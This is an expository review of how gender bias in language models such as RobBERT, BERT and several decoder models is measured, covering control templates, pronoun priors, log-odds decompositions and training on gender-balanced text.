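Using many templates limits the influence of any one wording, but it does not explain a preference for "he" that appears in all of them. If "he" is more likely than "she" in "[MASK] is a plumber", the reason may be the word "plumber", or the model may assign "he" a higher probability in almost any sentence. A control template helps to distinguish these explanations. It is a sentence in which the stereotype should have no effect, so any preference for "he" in it must have another cause.

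### RobBERT's three templates

Delobelle and colleagues give one of the clearest examples in the study that introduced the Dutch model RobBERT. They used the professions and gender ratings that Bolukbasi's team had collected from American crowdworkers. No such ratings existed for Dutch, so they translated the professions by hand and kept the English ratings. For neutral English words, they followed the European Parliament's guidelines and chose the inclusive Dutch word, such as "advocaat" for "lawyer" instead of the female form "advocate". They left out the few neutral professions whose translation fits only one sex.

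They put each profession into three templates, which *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* lists in full. They then plotted the difference in rank between the two pronouns against the profession's gender rating:

| Template | Meaning | Does the difference follow the stereotype? | Which pronoun ranks higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [MASK] is een [profession] | [MASK] is a … | yes | nearly always "he" |
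| [MASK] werkt als een [profession] | [MASK] works as a … | yes | nearly always "he" |
| [MASK] gaat naar een [profession] | [MASK] goes to a … | no | always "he" |

The last template, "[MASK] goes to a plumber", is the control. The pronoun refers to the customer, not the plumber, and a stereotype about plumbers gives no information about the sex of their customers. As Delobelle and colleagues expected, the difference in rank did not vary with the ratings in this template, though it did in the other two, where the pronoun refers to the person with the profession.

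Yet "he" ranked above "she" for every profession in the control and nearly every profession in the other templates, even those with a female suffix. The only exception was "actrice" (actress). The control makes it unlikely that the ranking for "nurse" shows that the model associates nursing with men, because "he" also ranks above "she" when the sentence is about somebody who visits a nurse. A reader who saw only the first two templates might have inferred such an association.

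The evidence is a plot, without correlation coefficients or confidence intervals. Ranks also do not show how far apart two probabilities are, so a flat pattern in the ranks is weaker evidence than a flat pattern in the probabilities.

Delobelle and colleagues suspect that "he" scores higher because the training text contains more about men, but they did not test this. The control suggests that the preference does not come from the professions, but it cannot identify the source. The plot would look the same if "he" were commonly used for people in general, or if men were associated with the verb "goes".

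### Separating the preference from the stereotype

A straight line can describe both findings. Let r be a profession's stereotype rating, from −1 for strongly female through 0 for neutral to 1 for strongly male. The log-odds of "he" against "she", meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, are then roughly

$$\log\frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})}=a+b\,r$$

The number a is the overall male preference, the log-odds for a neutral profession. The number b is the profession-dependent association, which measures how much the log-odds rise as the stereotype becomes more male. With invented numbers, a pattern like RobBERT's could look like this:

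| Profession | Rating r | Log-odds in "[MASK] is a …" | Log-odds in "[MASK] goes to a …" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | −1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| clerk | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| plumber | 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

In the test template, a is 1.0 and b is 0.8. "He" is 1.2 times as likely as "she" for the nurse, 2.7 times for the clerk and 6 times for the plumber. In the control, a is still 1.0 but b is zero. "He" is more likely than "she" in all six sentences, and the stereotype shows only in the differences between the professions.

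The log probability bias score subtracts a constant prior from the test scores. With a prior of 1.0, the scores become −0.8, 0 and 0.8, so the nurse leans female and the plumber male. With a prior of 2.0, they become −1.8, −1.0 and −0.2, and even the plumber leans female. The order stays the same, and the nurse and the plumber are always 1.6 apart, so the choice of prior affects a but not b.

Estimating a also requires shifting the crowd ratings, which run from 0 to 10, so that neutral is zero. Otherwise, a would describe the most female profession instead of a neutral one. The average log-odds is not the same as a, because it depends on which professions are listed. Adding two more professions like the plumber to the list above would raise the average from 1.0 to 1.32 without any change in the model.

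### Why counting pronouns mixes the two

de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotype and Skew*, made the same division for English models. They hid the pronoun in sentences from WinoBias, such as "The receptionist called the doctor and told [MASK] about a new patient", and recorded whether the model preferred the male or the female pronoun. Half of the sentences have a pronoun that fits the stereotype as the expected answer, and half have one that goes against it.

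They scored the answers with F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100 that counts both missed and wrongly chosen pronouns. Skew is the difference in F1 between male and female pronouns, and stereotype is the difference between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it. They average the absolute differences, so neither score has a direction. They also tried to remove the skew by hiding both professions, measuring the pronoun prior in what was left, and dividing by it:

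| Model | Stereotype | Skew | Stereotype, corrected | Skew, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 17.3 | 43.8 | 16.4 | 41.6 |
| BERT-large | 21.6 | 45.6 | 19.7 | 45.1 |
| DistilBERT | 1.3 | 61.2 | 2.1 | 53.8 |
| RoBERTa | 32.8 | 9.2 | 12.9 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 26.4 | 24.0 | 2.3 | 56.1 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 31.4 | 23.5 | 27.0 | 24.6 |

Models with a high skew tend to have a low stereotype score, and de Vassimon Manela and colleagues suggest a trade-off between the two. But the scoring alone could produce much of this pattern. In the invented example, the model chooses "he" for the nurse, the clerk and the plumber, so counting its choices gives maximum skew and no stereotype, even though the odds of "he" are five times as high for the plumber as for the nurse. DistilBERT almost never chose a female pronoun, so its stereotype score of 1.3 may mean either that the profession has little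 effect on its predictions or that the effect is not large enough to overcome its preference for "he".

The correction was supposed to lower the skew, but the skew rose in three of the six models. The stereotype score fell in five. RoBERTa went from slightly preferring female pronouns to strongly preferring male ones. If the prior had been a good estimate of *a*, subtracting it in log-odds would have brought the skew close to zero. Because each sentence had its own prior, the correction could also change the order of the professions, which subtracting a single constant could not do.

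De Vassimon Manela and colleagues also trained BERT further on text in which each example appeared in a male and a female version. This removed almost all of the measured stereotype but left a large male preference. Compared with a model trained on the same text without the swapped versions, the stereotype score fell from 7.9 to 0.1, but the skew fell only from 57.2 to 49.8. The paper reports instead that the training eliminated the skew (0.1) and left a stereotype score of 49.8, because the two columns in its results are swapped for all the retrained models. The F1 scores in the same row are 64.7 and 64.5 for male pronouns and 14.8 in both cases for female pronouns, which by the paper's own formulas gives a skew of 49.8 and a stereotype score of 0.1.

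### The dispute over the prior

Researchers disagree about whether the overall male preference belongs in a measure of bias. Kurita and colleagues treat it as a nuisance and subtract it. The RobBERT study treats it as evidence of a problem. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, which shares two authors with that study, describes the two views as opposites. It adds that the RobBERT study did not count the association between pronouns and professions as bias, because one expects it in a language with gendered nouns.

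The argument for subtracting is that a preference that is the same for every profession contains no information about any of them, so it cannot be a stereotype about nurses or plumbers. Such a preference can also have causes that have little to do with beliefs about men and women. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) tests 24 text-generating models in 30 European languages and finds the raw scores unusable as a measure of stereotyping. Masculine forms are more common in the training data and often consist of fewer tokens. The strength of the resulting preference for them varies between models and languages, so comparing raw scores across languages would largely compare these preferences.

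The argument for keeping the preference is that it affects the model's output. A program that fills in "he" for every doctor, clerk and nurse would have no profession-dependent association and would pass a test that measures only b. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues use this example to argue for measuring skew, since such a program treats everyone at work as a man. Users see the uncorrected prediction, and a woman whose application the program summarizes with "he" isn't helped by its doing the same to women in other jobs. *FairDistillation* explicitly takes this position for Dutch, arguing that a correlation with gender is not necessarily undesirable but that a prior under which all physicians are men is.

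That study also shows how much depends on the choice. It trained a smaller model to imitate RobBERT's predictions, but first set the probabilities of "he" and "she" to their average. The comparison model, RobBERTje, is a small version of RobBERT trained without this rule. A negative rank difference means that "he" ranks higher on average, and a positive log probability bias score means that the professions shift the pronouns in the stereotypical direction:

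| Model | Mean rank difference | Log probability bias score |
|---|---|---|
| RobBERT | −7.47 | 1.13 |
| RobBERTje | −6.66 | −0.45 |
| Model trained with the equal-pronoun rule | −3.98 | 1.14 |

When the prior counts as part of the stereotype, the equal-pronoun rule nearly halved the stereotype and ordinary compression barely changed it. Subtracting the prior reverses this result, so that ordinary compression removed the stereotype and the rule had no effect. *FairDistillation* attributes its result to the rule correcting the prior while still letting the rest of the sentence affect the prediction. This is consistent with a fall in *a* and no change in *b*, but a mean rank difference can also shrink because fewer other words rank between the pronouns.

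Each side is right for a different kind of claim. A claim about stereotypes of professions should rest on b, with the prior removed. If the claim is about what the model will write, a matters at least as much, and a corrected score omits it, so it makes sense to report both. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) does this for translation into languages that mark gender. It measures how often a model chooses a masculine form when the source gives no clue to gender, and reports that share separately as "Prior Bias". The share was about 85% for Llama 2 and TowerBase. TowerInstruct, a version of TowerBase trained to follow instructions, chose feminine forms about 25% of the time.

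Researchers can also remove the default without hiding any word. Rowe and colleagues compare the probability of a sentence such as '"I am emotional," he said' with that of the same sentence with "she", and convert the two probabilities into a masculine rate between 0 and 1. They average this rate over seven female and seven male stereotypes and measure each stereotype's distance from the average. In the invented example, the average of nurse and plumber is 1.0, which equals a. The method works if the female and male stereotypes are equally strong. If the male ones are stronger, the average moves towards "he", and a neutral sentence will appear to lean female.

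Their overall score, the masculine rate for male stereotypes divided by the rate for female ones, removes the default less completely. A strong default pushes both rates towards 1, which keeps their ratio close to 1 too. For example, a model with rates of 0.9 and 0.8 has a ratio of 1.13, while a model with rates of 0.5 and 0.4 has a ratio of 1.25. The second model seems more stereotyped by this score, but its gap in log-odds is only 0.41, compared with 0.81 for the first.

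### What each control removes

Most controls replace or move the profession, and each keeps different parts of the original sentence. Words that are gendered by definition are used instead to check whether the test can detect gender at all.

| Control | Example | What it accounts for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slots masked | [MASK] is a [MASK] | how common each pronoun is in this sentence pattern | the sentence may not be about a person, and the model still expects certain words in the second blank |
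| Different people | [MASK] goes to a nurse | the pronoun preference while the profession is visible | associations that do not depend on who has the profession, and the usual sex of the visitors |
| Generic noun | [MASK] is a person | the preference when the sentence is about a person | any male lean in the generic noun |
| Matched neutral phrase | "some store" for "a cosmetics store" | the effect of the rest of the sentence | differences between the specific and the general phrase |
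| Gendered by definition | [MASK] is a nun | nothing; it checks that the test detects gender | the size of the stereotype for other words |

Masking both slots removes the profession from the sentence but not from the model's expectations. If the model's predictions were fully consistent with each other, the prior would be an average over all the words w that could fill the second blank:

$$p_{\text{prior}}(\text{he})=\sum_w p(w)\,p(\text{he}\mid w)$$

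Suppose only "nurse" and "plumber" could fill the profession blank, with the log-odds from the example, and only "he" and "she" could fill the first blank. If the two professions are equally likely, the log-odds of the prior are 0.87. If the model gives "plumber" three times the probability of "nurse", they are 1.27. The zero point moves because the professions' probabilities change, even though the stereotypes stay the same. BERT's real predictions may not be consistent with each other in this way, and many of the words it predicts for the profession blank will not be professions.

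The control with different people avoids this problem because the profession stays visible, but the model's prediction then also depends on who visits whom. "[MASK] goes to a midwife" makes "she" likely because midwives' patients are women, whatever the model associates with midwives. Similarly, a barber's customers are mostly men. In both cases the visitor's likely sex matches the stereotype of the profession, so this control could correlate with the ratings even in a model without any stereotypes. Other professions make strange sentences, since people seldom go to a philosopher or an astronaut, and these sentences give a model less information to base a prediction on.

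Replacing the profession with a generic noun keeps the sentence about one person. When Alnegheimish and colleagues used "person" in the templates they tested, GPT-2 kept more than half of its preference for "he". De Vassimon Manela and colleagues made the same replacement in WinoBias, and BERT chose a female pronoun in only 12% to 16% of the sentences. These results are good evidence that the models have some preference for male pronouns even without a profession.

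But the remaining preference comes from the whole sentence, including its verbs and objects. *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (2025) found that replacing the occupation with "person" reduced the male lean only for object nouns, while action verbs stayed associated with men. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues found a similar effect in the BERT model they had retrained on balanced text. The model chose a female pronoun for the "person" in 28% of the sentences that described incompetent behaviour and in 14% of those that described competent behaviour. This influence of verbs and objects is an advantage if the control keeps the same ones as the test, because their effect then cancels in the comparison.

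A male lean in the generic noun itself is harder to remove. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026) studied how a model predicts hidden words for people in science fiction and general fiction. When the model replaced a neutral word with a gendered one, the replacement was masculine about twice as often as feminine. In a scene from a 1966 novel by the Strugatsky brothers, where people in cardboard masks hold mine detectors, the model assigned "Men" a probability of 0.83 in place of "People". A neutral noun therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral baseline, although the mine detectors probably account for part of the lean in this scene.

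A matched neutral phrase changes as little of the sentence as possible. In *Guilt by Association*, Hazel Chen and colleagues compare "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" with "Someone shopped at some store". They also checked the match with 21 concepts that have no gender stereotype, such as a coffee shop, which ideally would not have changed the log-odds of the pronouns. In sentences of this kind, the average change ranged from 0.07 towards "he" in one model to 0.48 towards "she" in another. A specific phrase can affect the pronouns even if it has no stereotype, and a control with a vague phrase does not account for that effect. The effect cancels out in an average over equal numbers of male and female concepts, but it can distort the result for either group alone.

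None of these controls shows whether the model has used the gender information in the sentence, but a test using words with a fixed gender does. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues replaced the professions in WinoBias with "Alice" and "Bob", so that each sentence had a correct pronoun. BERT scored about 95 for both male and female pronouns, and RoBERTa about 93. ALBERT-large scored 69 for female pronouns and only 19 for male ones. A model that cannot match "Bob" with "he" in these sentences will not give meaningful results for "doctor", and the researchers dropped the models that scored below 75.

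RobBERT does poorly on a check of this kind. It ranked "she" first for "actrice", but *FairDistillation* reports that it ranked "he" first for "nun". On the line above, a word that is female by definition should be so far to the female side that no ordinary preference for "he" could outweigh it. The result for "nun" means that either this preference is extremely strong or the model associates the word with women too weakly. In the second case, its results for other professions are also less reliable, especially for rare words.

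Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained another Dutch model, a BERT, from scratch and gave it sentences with a visible pronoun, such as "Zij is een loodgieter" (She is a plumber). They measured whether the profession's vector lay on the male or female side of a gender direction. The vectors matched the pronoun much more often when the pronoun fitted the profession's stereotype, and general profession words tended to stay on the male side even after "she". This shows that a model of this type can keep a word's usual gender association when the sentence contradicts it, but it does not show that the model would fill in the wrong pronoun, because the experiment measured vectors rather than predictions for a blank.

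### When a mere mention is enough

The control with different people assumes that a stereotype affects the pronoun only if the pronoun and the profession refer to the same person. *Guilt by Association* challenges this assumption with experiments on semantic leakage, in which a word in the prompt influences an unrelated part of the answer. For example, a model may complete a prompt about a man who likes yellow by writing that he works as a school bus driver.

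One explanation is that the model keeps its answers consistent with the earlier description of the man. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving the preference to somebody else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". They measured how often the model's answer was closer in meaning to "koalas" than the answer it gave without the first sentence. All nine models scored above the 50% expected by chance, and four scored higher than they did when both sentences were about one person, so the word seems to matter more than whom it describes.

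For gender they used 124 concepts with a male or female stereotype, including shops, sports, school subjects and occupations. In the direct condition the person is involved with the concept ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store"). In the indirect condition it is only present in the scene ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). They then measured how far the concept moved the log-odds of female and male words at the start of the next sentence, compared with a neutral control sentence:

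$$\text{shift}=\log\frac{p(\text{female}\mid\text{concept})}{p(\text{male}\mid\text{concept})}-\log\frac{p(\text{female}\mid\text{control})}{p(\text{male}\mid\text{control})}$$

For concepts with a male stereotype they reversed the sign, so a positive shift always follows the stereotype. They ran this measurement on four decoder models, which predict each word from the words before it:

| Model | Indirect as a share of direct | Indirect shift | Direct shift |
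|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88% | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63% | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Average | 81% | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Mentioning a concept indirectly, as in walking past a shop, had about four fifths of the effect of mentioning it directly, as in shopping there. On average over the four models, 119 of the 124 concepts moved the pronouns in the stereotypical direction in the indirect condition, so the effect does not come from a few extreme words. It also appeared in written answers. When Chen and colleagues asked nine models for the person's likely gender, the share of female answers rose from 14.2% after the neutral sentence to 34.8% after an indirect mention of a female concept.

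This weakens the control with different people. "[MASK] goes to a plumber" mentions a plumber, and if a mention is enough, the control contains most of the stereotype it is supposed to exclude. If the 81% share applied to the invented example, the control would have a b of about 0.65 instead of zero, with log-odds of 0.35 for the nurse and 1.65 for the plumber. Subtracting these from the test scores would leave −0.15 and 0.15, and a researcher would conclude that the stereotype was less than a fifth of its real size. A control that follows the stereotype therefore does not prove that the test is faulty, and researchers should measure the control's b before using it as a baseline.

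Still, the result does not settle the matter for BERT-style models. Chen and colleagues measured the pronoun after a finished sentence, where the next sentence can be about anyone. After "Someone mentioned a friend working as a nurse", one of their indirect sentences for occupations, "She" may well refer to the friend. In that case the model has applied the stereotype to the nurse, and no leakage has occurred. The sentences about shops do not have this problem, but those about occupations are the closest to RobBERT's test. In "[MASK] goes to a nurse", by contrast, the pronoun must refer to the visitor, and a masked language model has access to the whole sentence when it fills the blank.

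The 81% figure is also approximate, because the two conditions use different neutral sentences ("Someone shopped at some store" and "Someone was walking down the street"). The share differs between female and male concepts too. For female concepts, the indirect shift was between 68% and 83% of the direct one, while for male concepts it ranged from 35% in Qwen to more than 100% in Llama 3.2 and Mistral. All the prompts were in English.

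The evidence from Dutch masked models is mixed. RobBERT's control did not follow the stereotype, as one would expect if the model distinguished the visitor from the professional. However, Klein and colleagues' model often kept a profession's usual gender whatever the pronoun in the sentence, and such fixed associations could plausibly leak to other people. RobBERT's flat plot would be stronger evidence against leakage if it showed log-odds. Computing b from the probabilities in "[MASK] is een" and "[MASK] gaat naar een", with a confidence interval for each, would show how much of the stereotype remains when the profession belongs to somebody else.

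## Does having more text about men explain the preference for "he"?

RobBERT ranked "he" above "she" even when the sentence was about a plumber's customer, and Delobelle's team suspected that the model's training text contained more about men. This suspicion is reasonable because "he" occurs more than three times as often as "she" in the English Wikipedia, and a model that learns to predict hidden words is penalised less if it favours the more common one. But a text can contain more about men in two ways, and a control template can isolate only one.

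### More men overall, or more men in a profession

A text may mention men more often whatever the subject, or more often in some professions than in others. Suppose a model is trained only on sentences about nurses and plumbers and reproduces the shares of "he" and "she" exactly. The table gives the number of sentences with each pronoun in three invented texts. As before, a is the overall male preference and b is the profession-dependent association, with the nurse rated −1 and the plumber 1.

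| Text | Nurse, he : she | Plumber, he : she | Whole text, he : she | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 : 100 | 300 : 100 | 600 : 200 | 1.1 | 0 |
| B | 100 : 300 | 300 : 100 | 400 : 400 | 0 | 1.1 |
| C | 300 : 300 | 900 : 100 | 1,200 : 400 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Text A has three men for every woman in both professions, so the model prefers "he" equally for nurses and plumbers. Text B has equal numbers of men and women, but most of the women are nurses and most of the men are plumbers. Text C has both imbalances.

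In "[MASK] goes to a plumber", a model with no information about customers can only use the ratio for the whole text. Its log-odds would equal *a*, which is 1.1 after training on A or C and 0 after training on B. Subtracting this from the log-odds in "[MASK] is a plumber" removes the effect of overall coverage.

No control can divide b any further. A model trained on text C links plumbers with men because the text has nine times as many sentences about male plumbers as about female ones. This is a coverage effect, but a model also learns stereotypes this way, since text is its only source of information about plumbers. Coverage and stereotype are therefore not competing explanations for the profession-dependent association. One can still ask whether the text exaggerates the share of men among real plumbers, and whether the model exaggerates the share in its text. Answering the second question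 requires access to the training text.

If models prefer "he" because their training text contains more about men, the expected overall preference could be slight or strong, depending on which words one counts. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, rebuilt BERT's training text from Wikipedia and a collection of novels, because the original is no longer available. Male terms made up 1.83% of the words and female terms 1.30%, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. A model that reproduced this ratio would have log-odds of 0.34 in favour of men, compared with 1.2 for the ratio of "he" to "she" in Wikipedia. The most relevant count would be of "he" and "she" in the position that the template tests, such as the start of a sentence about a person.

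### A default that may not follow frequency

If frequency alone determined a model's default prediction, the default would always be the more frequent form. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, examined this for pronouns and verbs in an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sentence from left to right and keeps a running memory of it. Their method splits the score of a predicted word into contributions from each earlier word and contributions from constants that the network adds regardless of the input. The constants show what the network predicts when the sentence provides no evidence.

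In its last step, the network adds 7.75 to the score of "he" and 6.09 to the score of "she". Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios of probabilities, so this gap of 1.66 makes "he" 5.3 times as likely as "she" when their scores are otherwise equal. That is close to what we would expect from word frequency, since "he" was nearly four times as frequent as "she" in the Wikipedia text the network learned from. Constants deeper in the network also favoured "he". When Jumelet and colleagues kept only those deeper constants, "he" still scored higher than "she" in 85% to 98% of sentences.

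The full model preferred "he" only 1.2% of the time in sentences about two women, identified by words such as "bride". Stereotypically female jobs had a much weaker effect. The model still preferred "he" in 84.6% of sentences about two people in such jobs, compared with 100% for two people in stereotypically male jobs.

For verbs, the default was the less frequent form. The network had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, as in "The boys near the car greet". The plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as frequent in the training text as the singular forms, but the constants alone selected the singular in at least 93% of the main set of sentences. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the default does not follow directly from training frequency, but add that settling the question would require testing a wider range of models.

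The verb result may have a weakness, because the English plural form "greet" also appears in "to greet" and "will greet". If the count includes those uses, the singular could still be more common directly after a subject, where the model predicts the verb. The default would then follow frequency in that position rather than overall frequency. Either way, a count of "he" and "she" in the whole text cannot establish why a model prefers "he" in a given template.

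### Sentences without gendered words

Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text Without Gender-Related Language?*, approached the question from the other side, by removing words that the training text links with one gender. They measured the link with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

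$$\text{PMI}(w,g)=\log\frac{p(w,g)}{p(w)\,p(g)}$$

Here w is any word and g is a pronoun. Their score for a word is the difference between its PMI with "she" and its PMI with "he":

$$\delta(w)=\text{PMI}(w,\text{she})-\text{PMI}(w,\text{he})$$

A positive score means a link with "she", and a negative score means a link with "he". In the invented text C, "nurse" scores 1.1 and "plumber" scores −1.1, while both score zero in text A. Belem and colleagues computed the scores from the Pile, a large public collection of training text, by counting words that occur within ten words of each other.

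They then picked 500 words with scores near zero and asked ChatGPT to write short sentences containing each word, some with "he" and some with "she". They made a copy of each sentence with the other pronoun. A typical pair is "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". ChatGPT judged whether both versions sounded natural, and the researchers removed the pairs that failed. They also removed any sentence containing a word whose score was more than a chosen distance from zero.

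They ran 28 text-generating models on these pairs, on WinoBias and on Winogender, a similar set of sentences about occupations. A model counted as neutral on a pair if it rated neither version more than 1.65 times as likely as the other. The models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the pairs. Stricter limits on gendered words hardly changed the result. On the shortest ChatGPT sentences, the share of neutral pairs changed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

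Belem and colleagues expected no preference at all, since the sentences contain no words with a strong link to either gender. But that does not follow from their score, as rearranging its definition shows:

$$\log\frac{p(w,\text{he})}{p(w,\text{she})}=\log\frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})}-\delta(w)$$

The first term on the right is the overall surplus of "he", and δ is the part tied to the word. Removing words with a large δ reduces the word-specific part but leaves the overall surplus. If "he" were three times as common as "she" in the training text, a word with a δ of zero would also occur three times as often near "he" as near "she". A model that reproduced these counts would exceed the 1.65 limit on every pair, so the low share of neutral pairs is compatible with a simple coverage explanation.

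The direction of the preferences is harder to explain in that way. The table gives the percentage of pairs leaning female minus the percentage leaning male, after removing sentences with gendered words:

| Model | ChatGPT sentences of up to five words | WinoBias |
|---|---|---|
| MPT 30B | 58 | −72 |
| OLMo 7B | 48 | −72 |
| Pythia 12B | 21 | −55 |
| GPT-J 6B | 13 | −45 |
| Llama 2 70B | −27 | −65 |
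| OPT 6.7B | −51 | −62 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −52 | −63 |

Four of these models lean towards "she" in one set of sentences and strongly towards "he" in the other. A surplus of "he" in the training text would be the same for both sets, so it cannot explain both results. Something in the sentences must also affect the choice of pronoun, even though no single word in them is strongly linked to gender. Several weak links may add up, which the filter would miss because it checks only the most gendered word in a sentence. Or combinations of words may have a link to gender that the separate words do not. Belem and colleagues searched the sentences for hidden patterns and found no obvious ones.

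Models trained on the same text also differ in how often they are neutral. All the Pythia models were trained on the Pile, but the version with 6.9 billion parameters was neutral on 12% of the shortest sentences and the version with 12 billion on 31%. Removing duplicate passages from the training text raised the neutral share by 7 points for the smaller model and lowered it by 12 points for the larger one. These are text-generating models, and a masked model could respond differently to the same sentences, but the amount of text about men in the Pile does not by itself determine a model's score.

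### Training on known pronoun shares

A more direct test is to set the pronoun shares in the training text and see whether the model learns them. Schröder and colleagues did this with the base version of BERT and 258 occupations from the list that Bolukbasi's team used. They drew a random share of male pronouns for each occupation, so a model might see 60% "he" for nurses and 30% for engineers. They put the occupations into 30 templates, filled in the pronouns according to these shares, and trained BERT on the result for five rounds, hiding only the pronouns.

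They repeated this with 66 settings. The average share of male pronouns ranged from 25% to 75% across settings, which varied the overall coverage of men. The settings also differed in how widely the occupations were spread around that average, which varied the coverage by profession. With five models per setting, the experiment produced 330 in total.

To check what each model had learned, Schröder and colleagues put the occupations into 20 new templates and averaged the probability of the male pronoun for each occupation. They kept a model for further tests only if these averages explained more than 70% of the variation in the training shares (R² above 0.7). The shares were random, so they were unrelated to existing stereotypes about the jobs. This is strong evidence that more text about men in a profession is enough to make BERT predict "he" for it.

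But it is not an independent test of fill-in-the-blank scores, since the researchers used those scores to select the models. The training also closely resembled the test, because both used short templates with an occupation and a hidden pronoun. In ordinary training, BERT learns from pronouns scattered through long texts on many subjects.

The cosine scores had no such advantage, and they recovered the shares less well. The WEAT association for single words had an average R² of about 0.4, with large differences between models. The cosine with Bolukbasi's gender direction reached only 0.1. Schröder and colleagues attribute part of this failure to how the direction is computed. It is the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among gendered word pairs, which can differ from the average difference between male and female words. The score did worst in models where the two were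 far apart. A third measure, MAC, had an R² of about zero, which is unsurprising because it averages a word's distances from male and female words together.

Cosines were especially poor at detecting a shift shared by all occupations. Schröder and colleagues designed a score for this shift, the average cosine with the direction from female to male words, but its R² with the average preference in the fill-in-the-blank predictions was only 0.21. None of the other cosine scores was significantly related to that preference. A study that used only cosines could therefore miss most of an overall preference for "he".

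### One text, different scores

Tang and Jiang measured professions' scores in different runs of BERT, all trained on the same text, and found that the scores correlated at only about 0.6. Coverage alone therefore can't determine a profession's score, since it was the same for every run. If each run's score is a value common to all runs plus independent variation of the same size in each run, a correlation of 0.6 means that 60% of the variance between professions is common to the runs and 40% is specific to one run. Coverage can account for at most the common 60%. This estimate is rough because Tang and Jiang correlated ratios rather than their logarithms, so a few professions with very large ratios may have strongly influenced the correlation.

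The scores were also hardly steadier for common professions than for rare ones, which is weak evidence against the coverage explanation. The frequencies come from Google's counts of words in scanned books published since 1700, a different collection from the novels in BERT's training text. They also don't include how often each profession occurs with "he" or "she", which is needed to test the coverage explanation.

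The combined probability of the two pronouns, which Tang and Jiang call certainty and use to judge how natural a sentence is, did not predict stability either. Unnatural sentences are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the fluctuation. A more plausible reason is that the training penalty depends on all the hidden words in a very large text. A change in the pronoun probabilities for "locksmith" hardly affects the total, so training does little to keep them at one value.

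Coverage could still explain the average preference for "he". Most professions had a raw ratio above 1, which is consistent with a surplus of "he" in the text. But because the scores fluctuate, the coverage of one profession cannot be inferred from one trained model. A study that compares scores with pronoun counts should average over several training runs. Klein and colleagues trained a Dutch BERT on a known, deliberately unbalanced set of books and kept intermediate versions, so similar comparisons are possible in Dutch.

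### Training on balanced text

The usual way to balance a text is to add a copy of each gendered sentence with the gender reversed. If having more text about men causes the preference for "he", a model trained on the balanced text should lose it. Hossain and colleagues come closest to running this test for professions. They collected about 3,200 news sentences that contained "he" or "she" and one of their 60 occupations, such as "So the president's position is clear and she will not back down". They added the reversed copies and trained BERT further for 200 rounds.

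This removed nearly all of the preference their test had found in BERT's base version. In the large version, the score for "he" and "she" fell from 1.98 to 0.15, and the drops were consistent across five runs with different seeds. After separate training on sentences with "his" and "her", the base version's score for those words fell from 2.51 to 0.36.

The experiment shows that pronoun counts can change the preference, but not which counts matter. Every occupation appeared equally often with "he" and "she", which also made the pronouns equally frequent overall, so both coverage effects disappeared at once. The experiment also doesn't show where the original preference came from, because 200 rounds of training on a small text can overwrite a preference whatever its cause.

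Some of the swapped pronouns also refer to someone other than the person whose occupation is named, as in "The manager was taken aback by her directness". Swapping "her" for "his" here balances the pronouns that occur near "manager" without changing the manager's gender. A model could learn from such sentences that both pronouns are equally likely near any occupation, which would lower the test score without teaching it anything about managers.

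By contrast, when de Vassimon Manela's team trained BERT on swapped text, the measured stereotype almost disappeared but most of the skew towards male pronouns remained. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different training texts, amounts of training and tests. Together they suggest that a short period of balanced training does not reliably remove an overall preference for male pronouns, even when it removes the differences between professions.

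Training a model on balanced text from the start avoids the problem of overwriting. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) compares gender benchmarks on which a score of 50 means no preference for stereotyped sentences. BERT-large scored between 57.6 and 66.0 on the original and rebalanced versions of the benchmarks. A version trained from scratch on gender-swapped text scored 0 to 3.3 points lower. If these benchmarks measured only the effects of pronoun counts, the drop should have been much larger.

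In the same comparison, retraining with more dropout lowered one of the scores from 64.5 to 52.9. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training and does not balance the text. The lower score may mean less stereotyping, but it may also mean that the model learned less about language in general. Trhlik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between language ability and bias scores across 16 standard models.

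Trhlik and colleagues ran the best-controlled experiment of this kind. To keep the cost down, they trained a small relative of BERT on about 100 million words, including children's books, subtitles and speech to children, in which male terms are twice as frequent as female ones. Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered term made the text 59% longer, so they also trained a model on a text with the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences. If the extra length or the repetition lowered the bias score, the duplicates would lower it too.

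The reversed copies clearly lowered the score, while the random duplicates lowered it only slightly. The effect of the reversed copies was similar across four seeds. This is good evidence that gender imbalance in the text contributes to bias. The similar results across seeds do not contradict Tang and Jiang, because a score averaged over many sentences can stay the same while the scores of individual professions change.

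However, the bias score combines CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which also cover race, religion and other characteristics and do not compare "he" with "she" across a list of professions. The experiment therefore gives no separate values for a and b. It also balances both kinds of coverage, as Hossain and colleagues do.

The bias score may depend on what a text says about a group as well as how often it mentions the group. When Trhlik and colleagues removed all toxic sentences from the text, the score fell considerably. Removing the same number of other sentences did not have this effect. However, removing toxic sentences could also have changed the balance of male and female terms.

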